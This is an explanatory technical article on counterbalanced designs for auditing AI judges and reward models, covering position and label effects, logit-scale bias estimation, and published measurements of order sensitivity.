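# Counterbalanced experimental design for auditing reward models and AI judges

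## What are AI judges and reward models, and what is presentation order?

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score, compare or rank answers, usually ones written by other language models. A reward model scores answers during training. It outputs a number, or a written judgement that software converts to a number, and the training procedure pushes the model being trained toward answers that score higher. Developers use both because human readers are slow and expensive.

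AI judges and reward models can both return a different verdict when the same answers appear in another order, under other names or next to other text. Counterbalancing, a technique from the design of experiments, presents each answer equally often under each condition. Presentation effects then tend to cancel out when the results are averaged, and with enough conditions an auditor can also measure them.

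### Scores, comparisons and rankings

A scalar reward model reads one prompt and one answer and returns one number. Its developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one, with what *IRPM* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, describes as a Bradley–Terry loss. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, gives each answer a score r and sets the chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 at

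P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change them. Once trained, the model scores each answer in a separate pass, without any competing answer in its input.

A generative reward model is a language model trained to write out a judgement, often of two answers at once. People can read its reasons, and developers can use more computation on a verdict when it matters. It differs from an AI judge mainly in training and use. The judge is typically a general-purpose model given instructions, while the reward model is specially trained and its verdicts are used in further training.

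Judging comes in three formats: pointwise, pairwise and listwise. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, defines a pointwise model as one that maps a prompt and one answer to a score, and a pairwise model as one that maps a prompt and two answers to the better answer. A listwise judge receives several answers in one prompt and ranks them or rates each one. The prompts are short. For example, a pointwise prompt in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) asks for a brief explanation and a score from 1 to 10.

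The number of calls each method needs partly explains the choice between them. *RewardAnything* (2025) reports that, for n answers, the number of calls grows with n for pointwise scoring and with n squared for full pairwise comparison, while listwise scoring needs one call. Five answers take five calls with pointwise scoring, ten with pairwise comparison (twenty if every pair runs in both orders), and one with listwise scoring.

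A more accurate judging method can also be less stable. On the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), the open model Qwen3-235B ordered pairs correctly 69.8% of the time when it ranked whole lists and 58.1% when it scored answers singly. But its rankings held steady across paraphrases in only 16.3% of cases with lists, compared with 40.0% with single scores. A small scalar reward model from the Skywork family was about as accurate as Qwen3-235B with lists, at 70.0%, and more consistent than Qwen3-235B with either method, at 58.0%.

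Verdicts from these systems have three main uses. The first is training, where reinforcement learning needs a reward for every sampled answer. Comparing answers is attractive here because scoring each one separately can be too coarse. *RRC* (2026) trained a pointwise generative reward model and used the probability of its "good" label as the reward, but the probabilities clustered near certainty and barely separated answers of similar quality. Pairwise verdicts avoid this problem, but they have to be converted into numbers, and any effect of answer order on the verdict carries over into the reward.

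The second use is best-of-N selection, in which a system samples several answers and keeps the one the judge ranks highest. The third is leaderboards such as MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which rank chat models by an AI judge's verdicts. If a leaderboard always showed the judge one model's answers first, an order effect would change that model's win rate, and readers couldn't detect this from the table.

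### One pair of answers, four prompts

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4 changed its verdict after two answers swapped places. The question was about business etiquette in Japan, and the answers came from GPT-3.5 and the open model Vicuna-13B. The answers overlapped heavily, but one included a point about dress code and the other had points about using titles and avoiding direct eye contact. GPT-4 picked whichever answer came first, though the wording of both stayed the same. When it picked the dress-code answer, it gave the coverage of dress code as a reason, and when it picked the other, it cited titles and eye contact. Both explanations were plausible, so an auditor who saw only one would have had no reason to suspect that order had affected the verdict.

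Suppose the prompt labels the first answer "Response A" and the second "Response B". Swapping the answers then moves the dress-code answer from the first slot to the second, changes its label from "A" to "B", and places it after a rival answer, where before it followed only the question. A change in the verdict caused by the slot is a position effect, and one caused by the label is a label effect. The influence of earlier items or verdicts in the same prompt is a carryover effect.

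Labels are easy to detach from positions, since whoever writes the prompt can attach the names either way round. That gives four prompts for one pair of answers:

| Prompt | First slot | Second slot | The dress-code answer stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A": dress code | "B": eye contact | first, as "A" |
| 2 | "A": eye contact | "B": dress code | second, as "B" |
| 3 | "B": dress code | "A": eye contact | first, as "B" |
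| 4 | "B": eye contact | "A": dress code | second, as "A" |

The ordinary swap, which judges the same two answers once in each order, uses only prompts 1 and 2. Each answer's position and label change together, so either could cause a changed verdict. To address this, Zheng and colleagues added a version of their prompt with the assistants renamed. Anthropic's Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases under the default names but in 11.2% under the new ones, so much of its apparent bias toward the first position was a bias toward the name "Assistant A".

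Carryover is harder to isolate. In a pair, the second answer always follows the first, so reordering the answers can't separate the effect of being second from the effect of following a rival. Three or more items make this separation possible, because an item can be third after different predecessors. A plausible cause of some asymmetry of this kind is that most language models process text from left to right, so their internal representation of the first answer contains no information about the second. Zheng and colleagues suspected that either this architecture or the training data was responsible, but left the question open.

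The earlier material a judge sees can also be its own verdicts. Some judges check one answer against a list of criteria, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) distinguishes separate calls for each criterion from a batched call that returns all the verdicts together. In a batched call, the judge's context already contains its verdict on the first criterion when it produces the second.

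### The vocabulary of experiments

A factor is anything an experimenter varies on purpose, and its levels are the values it takes. The factors here are position, with the levels "first" and "second", and label, with the levels "A" and "B". A cell is one combination of levels, so the table above has four cells. A nuisance factor is one that may affect the result but is not what the experimenter wants to study. NIST's *Randomized block designs*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the operator, the time of day and the room temperature as examples. Position and label are nuisance factors for someone who wants to know which answer is better, but their effects are what someone auditing the judge wants to study.

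Two factors are confounded when their effects cannot be told apart. Course notes from Utah State University give the example of different corn varieties grown in different states. If one variety yields more, the cause could be the seed or the soil. The ordinary swap confounds position with label in the same way.

With the other two prompts, we can separate the effect of position from the effect of label. Suppose that over many runs the judge picks the dress-code answer 80% of the time when it comes first as "A", 70% when first as "B", 50% when second as "A" and 40% when second as "B". A factor's main effect is its average effect over the levels of the other factors. The main effect of position is the mean of 80 and 70 minus the mean of 50 and 40, or 30 percentage points. The main effect of label is the mean of 80 and 50 minus the mean of 70 and 40, or 10 points. With a swap alone, we would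 compare only 80 with 40 and get a difference of 40 points, which is the sum of the two effects.

The slot and name effects can also cancel out. Suppose a judge picks a response 60% of the time overall, but picks it 30 points more often in the first slot than in the second, and 30 points more often when it is named "B" than when it is named "A". Both halves of the swap would give a rate of 60%, so the judge would look perfectly steady. The two prompts left out of the test would give 90% when the response is first and named "B", and 30% when it is second and named "A".

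An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. In the first set of figures, the dress-code answer loses 10 points in either slot when its name changes from "A" to "B", so position and label do not interact. Content can also be a factor, with each question and its pair of answers as a level. If an answer loses 30 points when it appears second on the etiquette question but only 5 on an arithmetic question, order interacts with content, and a single average for "the position effect" does not describe either question.

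There are two standard ways to keep a nuisance factor from favouring one side. Randomisation leaves the assignment to chance, for example a coin toss that decides which answer goes first. It guards against influences that nobody thought of, but only on average: over 100 tosses the split will typically miss 50–50 by about five. Balancing fixes the split exactly, by running every pair in both orders. Rocke (2025), in *Randomized Block Designs*, passes on the usual advice to combine them, which is to block what one can and randomise against the rest. (A block is a set of measurements alike in some respect, such as all the verdicts on one pair of answers.)

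Percentages are an awkward unit for adding effects, since nothing can rise above 100%. Analysts therefore often work on the logit scale, where a probability p becomes the natural logarithm of its odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is about 1, 88% is about 2 and 95% is about 3; 27% is about −1. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the same curve, so the difference r₁ − r₂ is exactly the logit of the chance that answer 1 wins. A position effect then enters as one more term in the sum:

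logit of P(1 beats 2) = quality gap + position effect,

where the quality gap is the difference in merit between the answers, apart from how the prompt presents them. A push of 1 logit lifts an even contest from 50% to 73% but a near-certain win only from 95% to 98%. So a constant push can flip many close pairs and hardly any lopsided ones. That effects really do add on this scale is an assumption, and a convenient one.

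### From lifted weights to MT-Bench

Order effects in comparison were known long before computers. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, observed that the order in which people lifted two weights affected how they compared them. He named this the time-order error, and later researchers found it in hearing, vision and taste. Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, count the error as positive when people overestimate the first stimulus relative to the second, and negative when they underestimate it.

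They also disagreed about its cause. Some held that people perceive the two stimuli differently, others that people lean toward one response when unsure, which is a response bias. To test this, some experimenters varied whether they asked if the second stimulus was greater or less than the first, or if the first was greater or less than the second. Hellström and colleagues report that the error hardly changed, which counts against response bias as the whole explanation, though the dispute continues. Renaming the assistants in a judge's prompt is a similar test. It changes the answer format but keeps the order, to show which of the two the effect follows.

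The remedy came from agriculture, where Ronald Fisher proposed in 1925 that field experiments use Latin squares, plans in which each treatment appears once in every row and once in every column, so that differences in soil fertility would not favour any treatment. *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research* (Richardson, 2018) traces how psychologists adopted Latin squares in the 1940s to balance the order in which people met the conditions of an experiment. David Grant pointed out in 1948 that the smallest square, with two conditions in two orders, cannot separate the effect of the conditions from an interaction between order group and time. *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) introduced plans that also balance which treatment comes immediately before which.

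The AB/BA crossover trial in medicine uses the same two-order plan. Half the patients take drug A and then drug B, and the other half take them in reverse. A longstanding concern is carryover, meaning that the first drug may still be acting during the second period. In *The AB/BA crossover*, Senn reviews attempts to deal with this, judges a long-popular two-stage procedure unsafe, and concludes that any analysis rests on assumptions about carryover, which makes the washout period between drugs important. An AI judge needs no washout period between calls, because a fresh call with an empty context carries nothing over from the last one, but there is no washout within a single prompt.

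Researchers began swapping the order of answers shown to AI judges in the spring of 2023. In May, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that order alone could reverse a ranking. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions when Vicuna's answers came second and on 2 of 80 when they came first, even though the prompt told the judge to ignore the order. They proposed scoring each answer in both positions and averaging the scores. In June, Zheng and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, under which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts count as a tie. They also mentioned randomizing positions as an alternative for large samples.

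In October 2023, *JudgeLM* (2023), which trained its own judge, called judging each pair twice, once in each order, a compromise that doubles the time without making the judge more reliable. It added swapped copies of its examples to the training data instead. Even so, by late 2024 developers had widely adopted judging in both orders to produce the preference data behind reward signals, according to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024). *Judging the Judges* (2026) still names it as the most common mitigation for position bias. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends nearly the same method as in 2023, running every comparison in both orders and, if the preference flips, declaring a tie or sending the case to a person.

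## How much do position and labels change verdicts today?

Swapping the order of two answers changes about a tenth of some judges' verdicts and more than four fifths of others'. The share depends on the judge, the task and how close the answers are in quality. Some judges favour the first position, some favour the second, and a few favour different positions on different tasks.

### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

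In December 2025 Lin Shi and colleagues at Dartmouth College published *Judging the Judges*, a study of position effects in 15 AI judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. (The 2026 paper mentioned above is a different work with the same main title.) On MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 chat models with Vicuna-13B's answers to the same 80 questions. On DevBench, a software development benchmark, each judge compared the work of 10 models with a human's on 14 tasks of eight questions each. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, giving 4,800 verdicts per judge on MT-Bench and 2,240 on DevBench. The total is given as over 150,000 verdicts in the abstract but over 100,000 in the methods section.

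One of the study's three measures is repetition stability, which is how often a judge returns the same verdict on an identical prompt. Shi and colleagues ran a sample of prompts three times each, with the judge's sampling randomness left on, and took the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. Most judges averaged above 0.85, and GPT-4 reached 0.97. But a judge that tossed a coin would average 0.75, because with two options and three runs, at least two runs must agree.

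Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. It doesn't show which slot the judge favours when it is inconsistent, and preference fairness fills that gap. Let p be the number of inconsistent pairs that lean to the first slot, r the number that lean to the second, and n the number of all pairs. The raw score weights each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs:

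raw score = r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p).

Shi and colleagues then rescale the result to run from −1 (always the first slot) to +1 (always the second), with 0 for no lean. The raw score, (r² − p²)/(r + p), simplifies to r − p, so preference fairness is (r − p)/n. If a judge is inconsistent on 30 of 100 pairs, leaning to the second slot on 24 and to the first on 6, its position consistency is 0.70 and its preference fairness is +0.18.

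Here are the results for seven of the judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench: consistency | MT-Bench: fairness | DevBench: consistency | DevBench: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.70 | +0.22 | 0.69 | +0.29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | +0.23 | 0.84 | +0.03 |
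| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet look almost the same on MT-Bench but lean toward opposite slots on DevBench. Claude 3 Haiku is mediocre on MT-Bench and nearly useless on DevBench, where it leans toward the second slot in about three quarters of pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro improves to become one of the steadier judges on DevBench, although 13% of its replies there failed. An auditor who tested any of these judges on only one benchmark could badly misjudge its behavior on the other.

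Shi and colleagues also had four judges pick the best of three answers, using three orders that put each answer in each position once. GPT-4o's consistency was 0.68 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.67, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.70 on pairs to 0.34. Some drop is expected because three verdicts have to agree instead of two, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency dropped far more than the stronger models' did.

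### Close answers and long answers

Judges were much more consistent when one answer was clearly better. Shi and colleagues plotted consistency against each candidate model's win rate and got a U-shaped curve, lowest where the two sides won about equally often. Answer length mattered far less. In a stepwise regression, which adds and drops explanatory variables to find a compact model, length helped predict the direction of the position bias but hardly improved the fit. It did not help predict consistency, although the identity of the judge, the candidate model and the task did.

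The study calculates the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts, so low consistency forces the measured gap to be small. A candidate gets one point for a consistent win and half a point for a tie or an inconsistent pair, and the gap is the distance between its average and one half. Suppose a judge is inconsistent on 60% of a candidate's pairs. Those pairs contribute 0.30 to the average regardless of answer quality, so even if the candidate wins all the others, its average is only 0.70 and its gap 0.20. Part of the U-shape would therefore appear even if true quality had no influence.

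The broad finding is still plausible. The hardest pairs, those on which the 15 judges disagreed most, tended to be the ones where most judges showed a strong position effect. But this doesn't mean that position bias is stronger when answers are close, since a constant bias on the logit scale would also flip verdicts mostly on close pairs.

Many of the 30 chat models on MT-Bench were clearly stronger or weaker than Vicuna-13B, which should make a judge look more consistent in the headline figures than it would on answers of similar quality. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning mostly compare answers from the same model, so they probably involve more close pairs than a benchmark like this does.

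### Measurements from 2026

Four papers measured order effects in newer models, each in a different unit. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight judges pairs of chatbot answers that differed in where an advertisement appeared. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model to three judges' comparisons of summaries. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) used 250 pairs of mathematical proofs written for the proof checker Lean, with one correct and one faulty proof in each pair. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 judges on AI-written research proposals, with 500 comparisons per judge.

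| Study | What the number measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | Share of verdicts that change when the order does | 24.4% (Grok 4.1) to 44.1% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro); mean of eight judges 31.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fitted push toward the first slot; negative values favour the second | DeepSeek-V4-Flash −0.11; GPT-4o-mini −0.57; Claude Haiku 4.5 −2.35 |
| Ulusan and colleagues | Accuracy with the correct proof first, then second | Claude Opus 4.5: 85.0%, 69.7%; GPT-4o: 45.7%, 53.4%; DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B: 94.9%, 9.8% |
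| Chen and colleagues | Correlation between the overall-quality rankings from the two orders | 0.942 |

The figures in the last column can't be ranked against each other because the rows use different measures. The first row counts every change of verdict, in either direction. An accuracy gap measures only the net lean towards one slot, because pairs that favour the first slot cancel pairs that favour the second. The correlation in the last row describes a whole ranking, which can stay almost the same even when many individual verdicts flip.

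Two of these measures differ widely for the same judge in the proof results. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy differed by 15.3 points between the orders, but its choice changed on 35.1% of the pairs. The model picked the correct proof in both orders on 59.8% of pairs. It was right on 85.0% when the correct proof came first, so on 25.2% it was right only in that order, which means it chose the first slot both times. It was right on 69.7% when the correct proof came second, so it chose the second slot both times on 9.9%. The 35.1% is the sum of these two shares, and the 15.3 points is the difference between them.

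Those shares also let us compute Shi and colleagues' measures for the proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 has a position consistency of 0.65 and a preference fairness of −0.15. GPT-4o has a consistency of 0.47 and a fairness of +0.08, so it leaned toward the second slot on proofs, though it had leaned toward the first on MT-Bench. Some of these changes will be run-to-run noise, since Ulusan and colleagues left sampling randomness on.

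DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in writing Lean proofs, showed the most extreme position bias. When asked to compare two Lean proofs, it chose whichever came first in both orders for about 86% of pairs. Testing it only with the correct proof first would have given an accuracy of 95%. Most models tested favoured the first proof, but RISE-Judge-7B, which was trained specifically to judge, favoured the second, scoring 33.2% when the correct proof came first and 58.4% when it came second.

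Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of the push directly. Their model gives each pair a preference θ and each judge a bias β. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds of choosing a given answer are 2θ + 2β when it comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second. Adding the two cancels the bias, and subtracting them cancels the preference:

β = (log-odds when first − log-odds when second) / 4.

The position effect on the logit scale is therefore 2β. Based on the estimates in the table, for an evenly matched pair, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would choose the first summary about 45% of the time, GPT-4o-mini about 24% and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 1%. The raw counts are consistent with this. In Claude Haiku 4.5's 908 order-sensitive comparisons, it chose the second slot both times in 794 and the first slot both times in one.

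Order can still change verdicts when β is small. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-sensitive comparisons, choosing the second slot both times in 68 of them and the first slot both times in 38. The statistical model gives each judge one constant position effect, so preferences for opposite slots on different pairs mostly cancel out in the estimate.

The advertising study also found that a stronger model, GPT-5.4, could change its verdicts with presentation order while having little average preference for either position. Ai and colleagues counted changed verdicts and fitted a term for presentation order. For GPT-5.4, the term was close to zero on overall preference, and the model chose the first version 49% of the time when it did not declare a tie. Yet 13% of those verdicts changed with the order when the advertisement carried a "Sponsored" marker, and 23% changed when it did not. Of the other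 seven judges, six favoured the second version on this question and Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first. With the marker, Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned most towards the second, by nearly 0.9 logits. People who judged the same material in randomised order chose the left-hand version 51% of the time.

The question affected how often verdicts changed about as much as the choice of judge did. With the marker present, the eight judges changed 22% of their verdicts on which advertisement was easier to notice and 42% on which one a reader would be more likely to click. GPT-5.4 changed 13% of its verdicts on how naturally the text flowed and 52% on clicks. These pairs are a hard test because the two texts differ only in the advertisement, which has a median length of 25 words. The rates would probably be lower for two independently written answers, but they are a reason for caution when a judge compares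 very similar texts.

### Generative reward models

Reward models trained to compare answers can be just as sensitive to answer order. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on six benchmarks in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with the answers in the dataset's order, with every pair flipped, and with pairs flipped at random.

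RRM-7B, a reward model that reasons before it gives a verdict, scored 75.8% on PPE-IFEval, a test of instruction following, when the answers were in one fixed order. It scored 29.6% in the opposite order and 51.0% when the order was randomized, which is about what guessing would give. On IFBench, another benchmark, its scores under the same three conditions were 74.2%, 30.2% and 53.2%. A developer who saw only the better order would have thought the model fairly good at this task, when it had almost no ability to tell the answers apart.

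| Reward model | Average spread across the three orderings, in points |
|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 22.08 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 6.15 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 4.58 |
| Rubric-RM | 2.47 |
| Rubric-ARM | 1.27 |

The spread is the highest score minus the lowest, averaged over the six benchmarks. It can miss a position effect, because if a dataset puts the better answer first in half the pairs, a judge that favours the first slot gains as much accuracy on that half as it loses on the other, and flipping every pair leaves its overall accuracy unchanged. RRM-7B's large gaps could only appear because those benchmarks mostly keep the better answer in one slot. A small spread is therefore weaker evidence of stability than a low count of changed verdicts would be. Small spreads also include some sampling noise, so the difference between 2.47 and 1.27 may not mean much.

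In Xu and colleagues' own system, Rubric-ARM, one model writes criteria for the task and a second applies them to the two answers. They shuffled the order of the answers while training the second model and credit this with much of its stability. That is plausible, but their test compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling. Writing criteria first may explain part of the gain, because Rubric-RM, an earlier system that also does this but learns from examples without reinforcement learning, was already fairly stable. When Xu and colleagues used Rubric-ARM to train another model by reinforcement learning, they still ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the two results.

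### How much of this is the label?

Most of these figures combine a position effect with a label effect, because Shi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Ai and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all label the first answer A and the second B in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's push of nearly zero could mean that neither position nor label affects it much, or that the two effects nearly cancel.

The renaming test on Claude-v1 is a reason to take this seriously, although that model dates from 2023. In a more recent test by Ai and colleagues, on answers with the "Sponsored" marker, the open model Qwen3-8B at first matched 78% of the human verdicts for version B but only 20% of those for version A. They then trained it on human preferences, adding copies of the examples with the two versions swapped and relabelled to match their new positions, and it matched 67% and 49%. The training made the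 model much more balanced, but here too the figures don't show whether it had favoured the second slot or the letter "B".

If the letter causes the bias, new labels may remove it without extra runs, but if the slot causes it, relabeling will do nothing and the answers have to change places. To tell which is the cause, an auditor needs the two prompts that an ordinary swap leaves out.

### Are newer models less affected?

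Newer AI judges are somewhat more consistent on some tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more consistent than Claude 3 Opus on both of Shi and colleagues' benchmarks. OpenAI's models improved slowly on Lean proofs. GPT-4o made the same choice in both orders on 47.0% of pairs, GPT-4.1 on 49.6%, and GPT-5.2 on 51.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 64.9%.

But the trend is unreliable. On MT-Bench, the original GPT-4 was more consistent than the later GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 is newer than GPT-4o-mini, but its bias toward the second slot was about four times as large. A judge can also be consistent because it is consistently wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the same choice in both orders on 98.4% of the proof pairs and never chose the correct proof in both.

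We can't safely assume that a result for one model holds for related models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the least biased of the three judges on summaries, while the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed more verdicts than any other judge in the advertising study. Both the models and the tasks differed, so these two results don't show which difference matters more. Until someone tests successive generations of a model on the same pairs, varying slots and labels separately, it is safest to assume that a new judge needs its own test on the material it will judge.

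## What does running both orders achieve, and what does it hide?

Running both orders stops a judge's position bias from favouring one answer over the other. It does not recover how strongly the judge prefers an answer, and a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the answers can still appear perfectly balanced. How much information is lost depends on how the auditor combines the two verdicts.

### Separating preference from bias

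Let A and B be two answers, whatever labels the prompt gives them. Let q be the judge's preference for A on the logit scale, and b its push toward whichever answer comes first. The push helps A in one order and hurts it in the other:

logit of P(A wins when first) = q + b

logit of P(A wins when second) = q − b

Half the sum of the two lines is the preference q, and half the difference is the bias b. Zhang and colleagues fitted this model to summary comparisons, with b equal to twice their β, and Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fitted it to 21 AI judges in *DIAL*. In an ordinary swap, b includes any label effect. q is only what the judge prefers, so if the judge favors long answers, that preference is part of q and swapping will not remove it.

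Suppose q is 0.5 and b is 2. The judge then chooses A 92.4% of the time when A comes first (a logit of 2.5) and 18.2% of the time when A comes second (a logit of −1.5). These percentages average 55.3%, but a judge with the same preference and no bias would choose A 62.2% of the time. Averaging the logits instead gives (2.5 − 1.5)/2 = 0.5, which converts back to 62.2%.

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders understates the margin of preference because a strong bias pushes one probability toward 100% and the other toward 0%, where a modest preference can hardly move either. Cai and colleagues prove that, whenever there is both a bias and a preference, the average is closer to 50% than the unbiased probability but on the same side of 50%, so averaging still gives the right winner for the pair.

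*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) averages probabilities in this way and describes the position bias as removed "by construction". Averaging stops the bias from favouring either answer, which is enough for picking a winner, but the bias can still affect the margin. The margin matters when it is used as a training reward or a confidence estimate, or when software weights several judges by how sharply they distinguish good answers from bad.

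In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of the loss for that last use. They define a judge's sensitivity as the change in its log-odds when the quality gap grows by one unit. For answers of nearly equal quality, averaging the two orders multiplies the apparent sensitivity by about 1 − D², where D is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the rate at which it picks the second. With b = 2, those rates are 88.1% and 11.9%, so D is 0.762 and the factor is 0.42. The worked example gives nearly the same factor, since 55.3% is only 0.21 logits, or 43% of the true 0.5.

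In real judgments the loss was usually small. Across 15 judges, the median sensitivity after swapping and averaging was 93% of the value from a model with a position term. The figure was 54% for Llama-4-Scout and 71% for gemma-3n-E4B. A panel that gave less weight to insensitive judges would penalize these two partly for a position effect that the swap was supposed to remove. *Who can we trust?* (2026) is exposed to this problem because it combines verdicts from several judges and averages the probabilities from the two orders before fitting its Bradley–Terry model.

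### Getting b from plain verdicts

Logits can't be usefully averaged from single verdicts, because a single verdict is a probability of 0 or 1, and the logit of either is infinite. The auditor needs the judge's internal probabilities or many repeated runs, and even 20 runs still give an estimate of 0 or 1 if they all agree.

Plain verdicts are still enough to estimate b when there are many pairs. Suppose the judge runs once in each order and must pick a winner. For any pair, the ratio of the chance that it picks the first slot both times to the chance that it picks the second slot both times is e to the power 2b. The preference q cancels because it helps the first slot in one order as much as it hurts that slot in the other. Half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two counts therefore estimates b, even if the pairs differ widely in quality.

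Zhang and colleagues' data allow a rough check. GPT-4o-mini picked the summary shown first in both orders in 27 comparisons, and the one shown second in both orders in 273. The ratio gives a bias of 1.16 logits toward the second slot, close to the 1.14 in their fitted model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, with counts of 1 and 794, the same calculation gives 3.3 against a fitted 4.7, but a single comparison is too few to estimate the ratio reliably. The method also assumes that b is the same for every pair, which only the designs in a later section can test.

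Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, separated preference from bias on a cruder scale, where verdicts run from +2 (a strong win for slot A) to −2 (a strong win for slot B). Each judge compared 500 pairs in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B each leaned toward slot B by 0.33 points, and Nemotron-3-Nano leaned toward slot A by 0.89. They also had each judge compare an answer with itself, where the preference must be zero and any verdict other than a tie comes from the slot or label. Qwen called a tie 99.6% of the time, DeepSeek 95.8% and Nemotron 42.3%. Nemotron's lean showed up even between identical texts, while the other two judges' lean almost vanished, which suggests that their bias depends on some difference between the answers.

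Their data also include a tournament without a swap, which compared every pair of candidates once and always put the earlier-listed candidate in slot A. If listing order had no effect, each of the four candidates should come top about 25% of the time. Nemotron selected the first-listed candidate 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek selected the last-listed one 44.6% of the time.

### Five ways to combine the orders

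Most audits use one of five rules. The table applies each rule to three judges: the one in the worked example, one that tosses a fair coin, and one that always picks the first slot. In every case, A is the correct answer, each order is run once and independently, and there are no ties.

| Rule | q = 0.5, b = 2 | Coin toss | Always first slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | A 55.3% | A 50% | A 50% |
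| Average the logits | A 62.2% | A 50% | undefined |
| Count inconsistent pairs as ties | A 16.9%, B 6.2%, tie 76.9% | A 25%, B 25%, tie 50% | tie 100% |
| Require both orders correct | 16.9% | 25% | 0% |
| Use one random order per pair | A 55.3% | A 50% | A 50% |

Counting inconsistent pairs as ties, with half a point for each tie, gives the same expected win rate as averaging, and so the same shrinkage toward 50%. In the example, A gets 16.9% plus half of 76.9%, which is again 55.3%. Gondara and colleagues point out that a judge that settles fewer comparisons pulls every win rate toward 0.5, so win rates from different judges are not directly comparable. The tie rule does add a record of which pairs flipped, provided someone keeps it. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) publishes the order-sensitive pairs alongside its ranking for this reason. It also counts each pair as one observation, since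 treating the two orders as independent would double the apparent sample size.

The tie rule discards the strength of each verdict. In the worked example, the judge assigns a much higher probability to A when A comes first than to B when B comes first, and that difference is evidence for A. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested ways of combining the two orders in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using Llama-3.1-8B as the judge on RewardBench, a test set of answer pairs with known preferences. Taking a verdict in each order and then combining them gave 56.7% accuracy, with half credit for ties. Averaging the judge's probabilities first and then taking one verdict gave 73.1%. The two methods can differ only on pairs where the orders disagree, so those pairs held a good deal of usable information. But forcing a winner also raised the squared error of the predictions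 from 0.240 to 0.265, because a firm verdict on a doubtful pair produces a large error when it is wrong. Keeping a graded preference instead lowered the error to between 0.207 and 0.222.

Requiring a judge to be correct in both orders works only where the right answer is known. *J1* (2025), which trained judges by reinforcement learning, reports accuracy under this rule beside the accuracy in each order and the rate of flips and ties. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) reports it beside accuracy on a single random order. Reporting both figures is useful because a coin-tossing judge and one that always picks the first slot both score 50% on a random order, but 25% and 0% when both orders must be right. The stricter figure is easy to misread on its own, because a judge can prefer the correct answer and still score below a coin toss, as the one in the worked example does.

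Running each pair once, in a random order, takes half as many calls as running both orders. It estimates the same average, but a single verdict can't show whether the other order would have reversed it. For a fixed number of calls, the better choice depends on the size of the bias and how much the pairs vary. If every pair had the values in the worked example, random orders would need more than twice as many calls to estimate A's win rate equally precisely, because randomly choosing which answer comes first adds noise. If the bias is negligible and the pairs vary a lot, it is better to use the calls on new pairs.

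Even if each pair is judged in only one order, the results can still determine b if the comparisons form a loop. Suppose X comes first against Y, Y first against Z, and Z first against X. The three quality gaps add up to zero, so the log-odds for the first slot add up to 3b. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this condition.

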